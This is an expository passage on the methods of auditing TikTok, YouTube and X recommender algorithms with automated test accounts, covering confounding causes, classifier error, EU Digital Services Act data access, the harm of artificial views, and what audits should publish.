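A GDPR request is a limited check because it shows what the platform has stored, not what its recommender uses. An account could have a complete watch history and still receive a restricted feed. A better test would have a few volunteers follow the script by hand on ordinary phones while the automated accounts run. If the automated accounts' feeds consistently differed from the volunteers', the auditor would know that the results might not apply to people.

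Platforms also run experiments on ordinary users. The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026) describes a New York lawsuit over "ghost" and "placebo" tests involving thousands of children and teenagers who tried to turn on a safety feature. According to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026), the suit alleges that TikTok gave some users features that did not work and measured engagement and advertising revenue. TikTok disputes the allegations. The case does not concern auditors' accounts, but if the allegations are true, an auditor who tested such a feature on one or two accounts might have tested a version that did nothing.

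Platforms that dispute an audit often criticise its accounts, as TikTok did with the six accounts of supposed 13-year-olds in The Looks Trap. It is unclear from either the audit or TikTok's objection whether TikTok had treated those accounts as suspicious, but TikTok's records should show this.

Other disputes are about why a platform recommended something. Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025) covers an audit of TikTok by the campaign group Global Witness before Poland's presidential election. TikTok showed the group's test accounts five times as much content supporting the nationalist Karol Nawrocki as content supporting the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski. Global Witness implied that this did not reflect the candidates' popularity. As a possible explanation, the article mentions that right-wing posts are often provocative and so attract more likes, shares and comments.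 If so, even perfectly realistic accounts would have received more right-wing posts, and TikTok might have had no preference for either candidate.

### Three causes of a changed result

If a repeated audit gives a different result, the platform may have changed its algorithm, users may be posting different videos, or the researchers may have used a different method. A copy of the Wall Street Journal's depression account received only two videos about depression, while two comparison accounts in Finland with no interest in depression received six and four out of a similar total. Aarne attributed the copy's result to the algorithm, but these counts are too small to show which of the three causes was responsible.

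Different records are needed to identify each cause.

| Possible cause | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Method | results of the old and new scripts run at the same time; original recommendations, so that researchers can relabel them |
| Supply of videos | dated counts of new videos on each side of a topic; feeds of untrained accounts |
| Algorithm | dates and descriptions of changes to ranking; the platform's record of which experiments each account was in |

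Suppose an audit in 2022 found that 40% of a feed matched the accounts' interests, and a new team using a new script finds 20% in 2026. If the team also runs the 2022 script in 2026 and gets 28%, the change of script explains eight points of the fall. The other 12 must come from changes in the algorithm or the supply of videos, or from noise.

To be comparable, two audits must also label videos the same way. Kaplan and colleagues used OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, which recognised about 79% of the cooking videos in a test. If 40% of a feed were cooking videos, it would identify about 32% of the feed as cooking. A later audit of an unchanged feed with a perfect classifier would find 40%, and TikTok would appear to have begun recommending more cooking. Relabelling the old videos with the new classifier would remove this error if someone had kept the text and transcripts.

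Researchers have to record which posts are available to recommend at the time of the audit. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared the feeds of test accounts with what researchers could later retrieve through the platforms' official data services. The TikTok accounts ran from July to November 2024, and the researchers requested the data between March and June 2025. By then, some posts were unavailable because users had deleted or hidden them or the platform had removed them. A count made months later would therefore underestimate how many posts TikTok could have recommended, probably most on topics it moderates heavily.

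Untrained accounts give a rough indication of how many climate videos people post. If these accounts also receive fewer climate videos than before, people may be posting fewer, or TikTok may have started to demote the topic for everyone. Only a separate count of new uploads could distinguish between these explanations.

The algorithm is the hardest of the three to check. X's published code helps a little, because researchers can compare the versions before and after its 2025 update, which added 65,319 lines in a single batch. But the publication date does not show when X started using each change. Bekavac and Mayer describe a setting that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Its default value is 0.75, but X can use a different value without changing the published code. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the published code.

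### What European law allows

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data that are publicly accessible on the platform. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, meet other conditions, and use the data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children.

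Mosnar and colleagues interpret this as permission to break a platform's terms of service by running automated accounts, as long as the research concerns such risks. That reading is generous, because the paragraph is about access to public data and does not mention test accounts, and a feed that only one account can see is not obviously public. The provision also does not require platforms to leave auditors' accounts alone. Mosnar and colleagues argue that platforms should offer some way to exempt legitimate research from bans.

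Article 40(4), which gives vetted researchers access to non-public data, could be more useful for explaining why a result has changed. Researchers could ask how many recent videos on a topic were eligible for recommendation, when the ranking changed, and whether the platform had restricted any of the audit's accounts. Aarne likewise concludes that outside audits can identify problems but diagnosing them requires access to a company's engineers and internal data.

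### The cost of artificial views

An audit could still cause harm even if the law permitted it. Each artificial view or like can make a video look more popular than it is, and the platform may then recommend it to more people. During seeding, Haroon and colleagues' profiles made 9.9 million views of videos from a pool of 23,735, an average of about 417 views per video. If YouTube counted these views, they would nearly double the total of a video with 500 views but make little difference to one with a million.

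Mosnar and colleagues limited the number of accounts, concentrated on popular videos and afterwards reversed every action they could. These precautions are sensible, but an account can withdraw a like but not a view, and withdrawing a like does not undo any recommendations it has already caused. Auditors of conspiracy theories may also need to study obscure videos. They could limit the harm by spreading views over many videos and not liking anything unless the experiment is about likes. They should also request the accounts' data before reversing any actions, or they will lose the evidence of what the platform recorded.

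### What to publish

Mosnar and colleagues released their code, data and analysis, and Pecher and colleagues published their analysis code. Software for controlling accounts soon stops working as websites change, so other researchers also need a written description precise enough to rebuild it. A report should include:

- **Seeding videos:** the identifier, title, creator, label and order of every video, along with any search terms.
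- **Dose:** the seconds spent on each video, and the start and end of every session. These should be the actual figures as well as the planned ones.
- **Script:** the rules for watching, skipping, liking and following. If a language model made the choices, the report should give its exact version, settings and instructions, and record every decision, because the company may later withdraw the model.
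- **Account losses:** the group, date and apparent reason for each failed, restricted or banned account, including those that disappeared after the audit.
- **Raw recommendations:** every recommended video in order, with the time, account, surface, and the views and likes it had then. Control and untrained profiles need the same records.

Full records can include personal information about the people who made the videos, some of whom may have since deleted their videos. Researchers can publish video identifiers and labels openly and share transcripts only with researchers who agree to protect them.

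Repeating a whole audit will often be too expensive. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, required people to monitor the accounts continuously. It covered four topics in one location, with ten days of main data collection, but concludes that its findings should apply to other topics and locations. That is too optimistic, because Pecher and colleagues found large differences between topics on TikTok.

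Repeating a small part of an audit regularly is a way to detect changes with less work. A team could run eight trained and eight control accounts every month, with the same script and new seeding videos chosen by the same rule. When the team has to change its software because of the website, it would run the old and new versions side by side if the old one still works, and otherwise record the date of the change.
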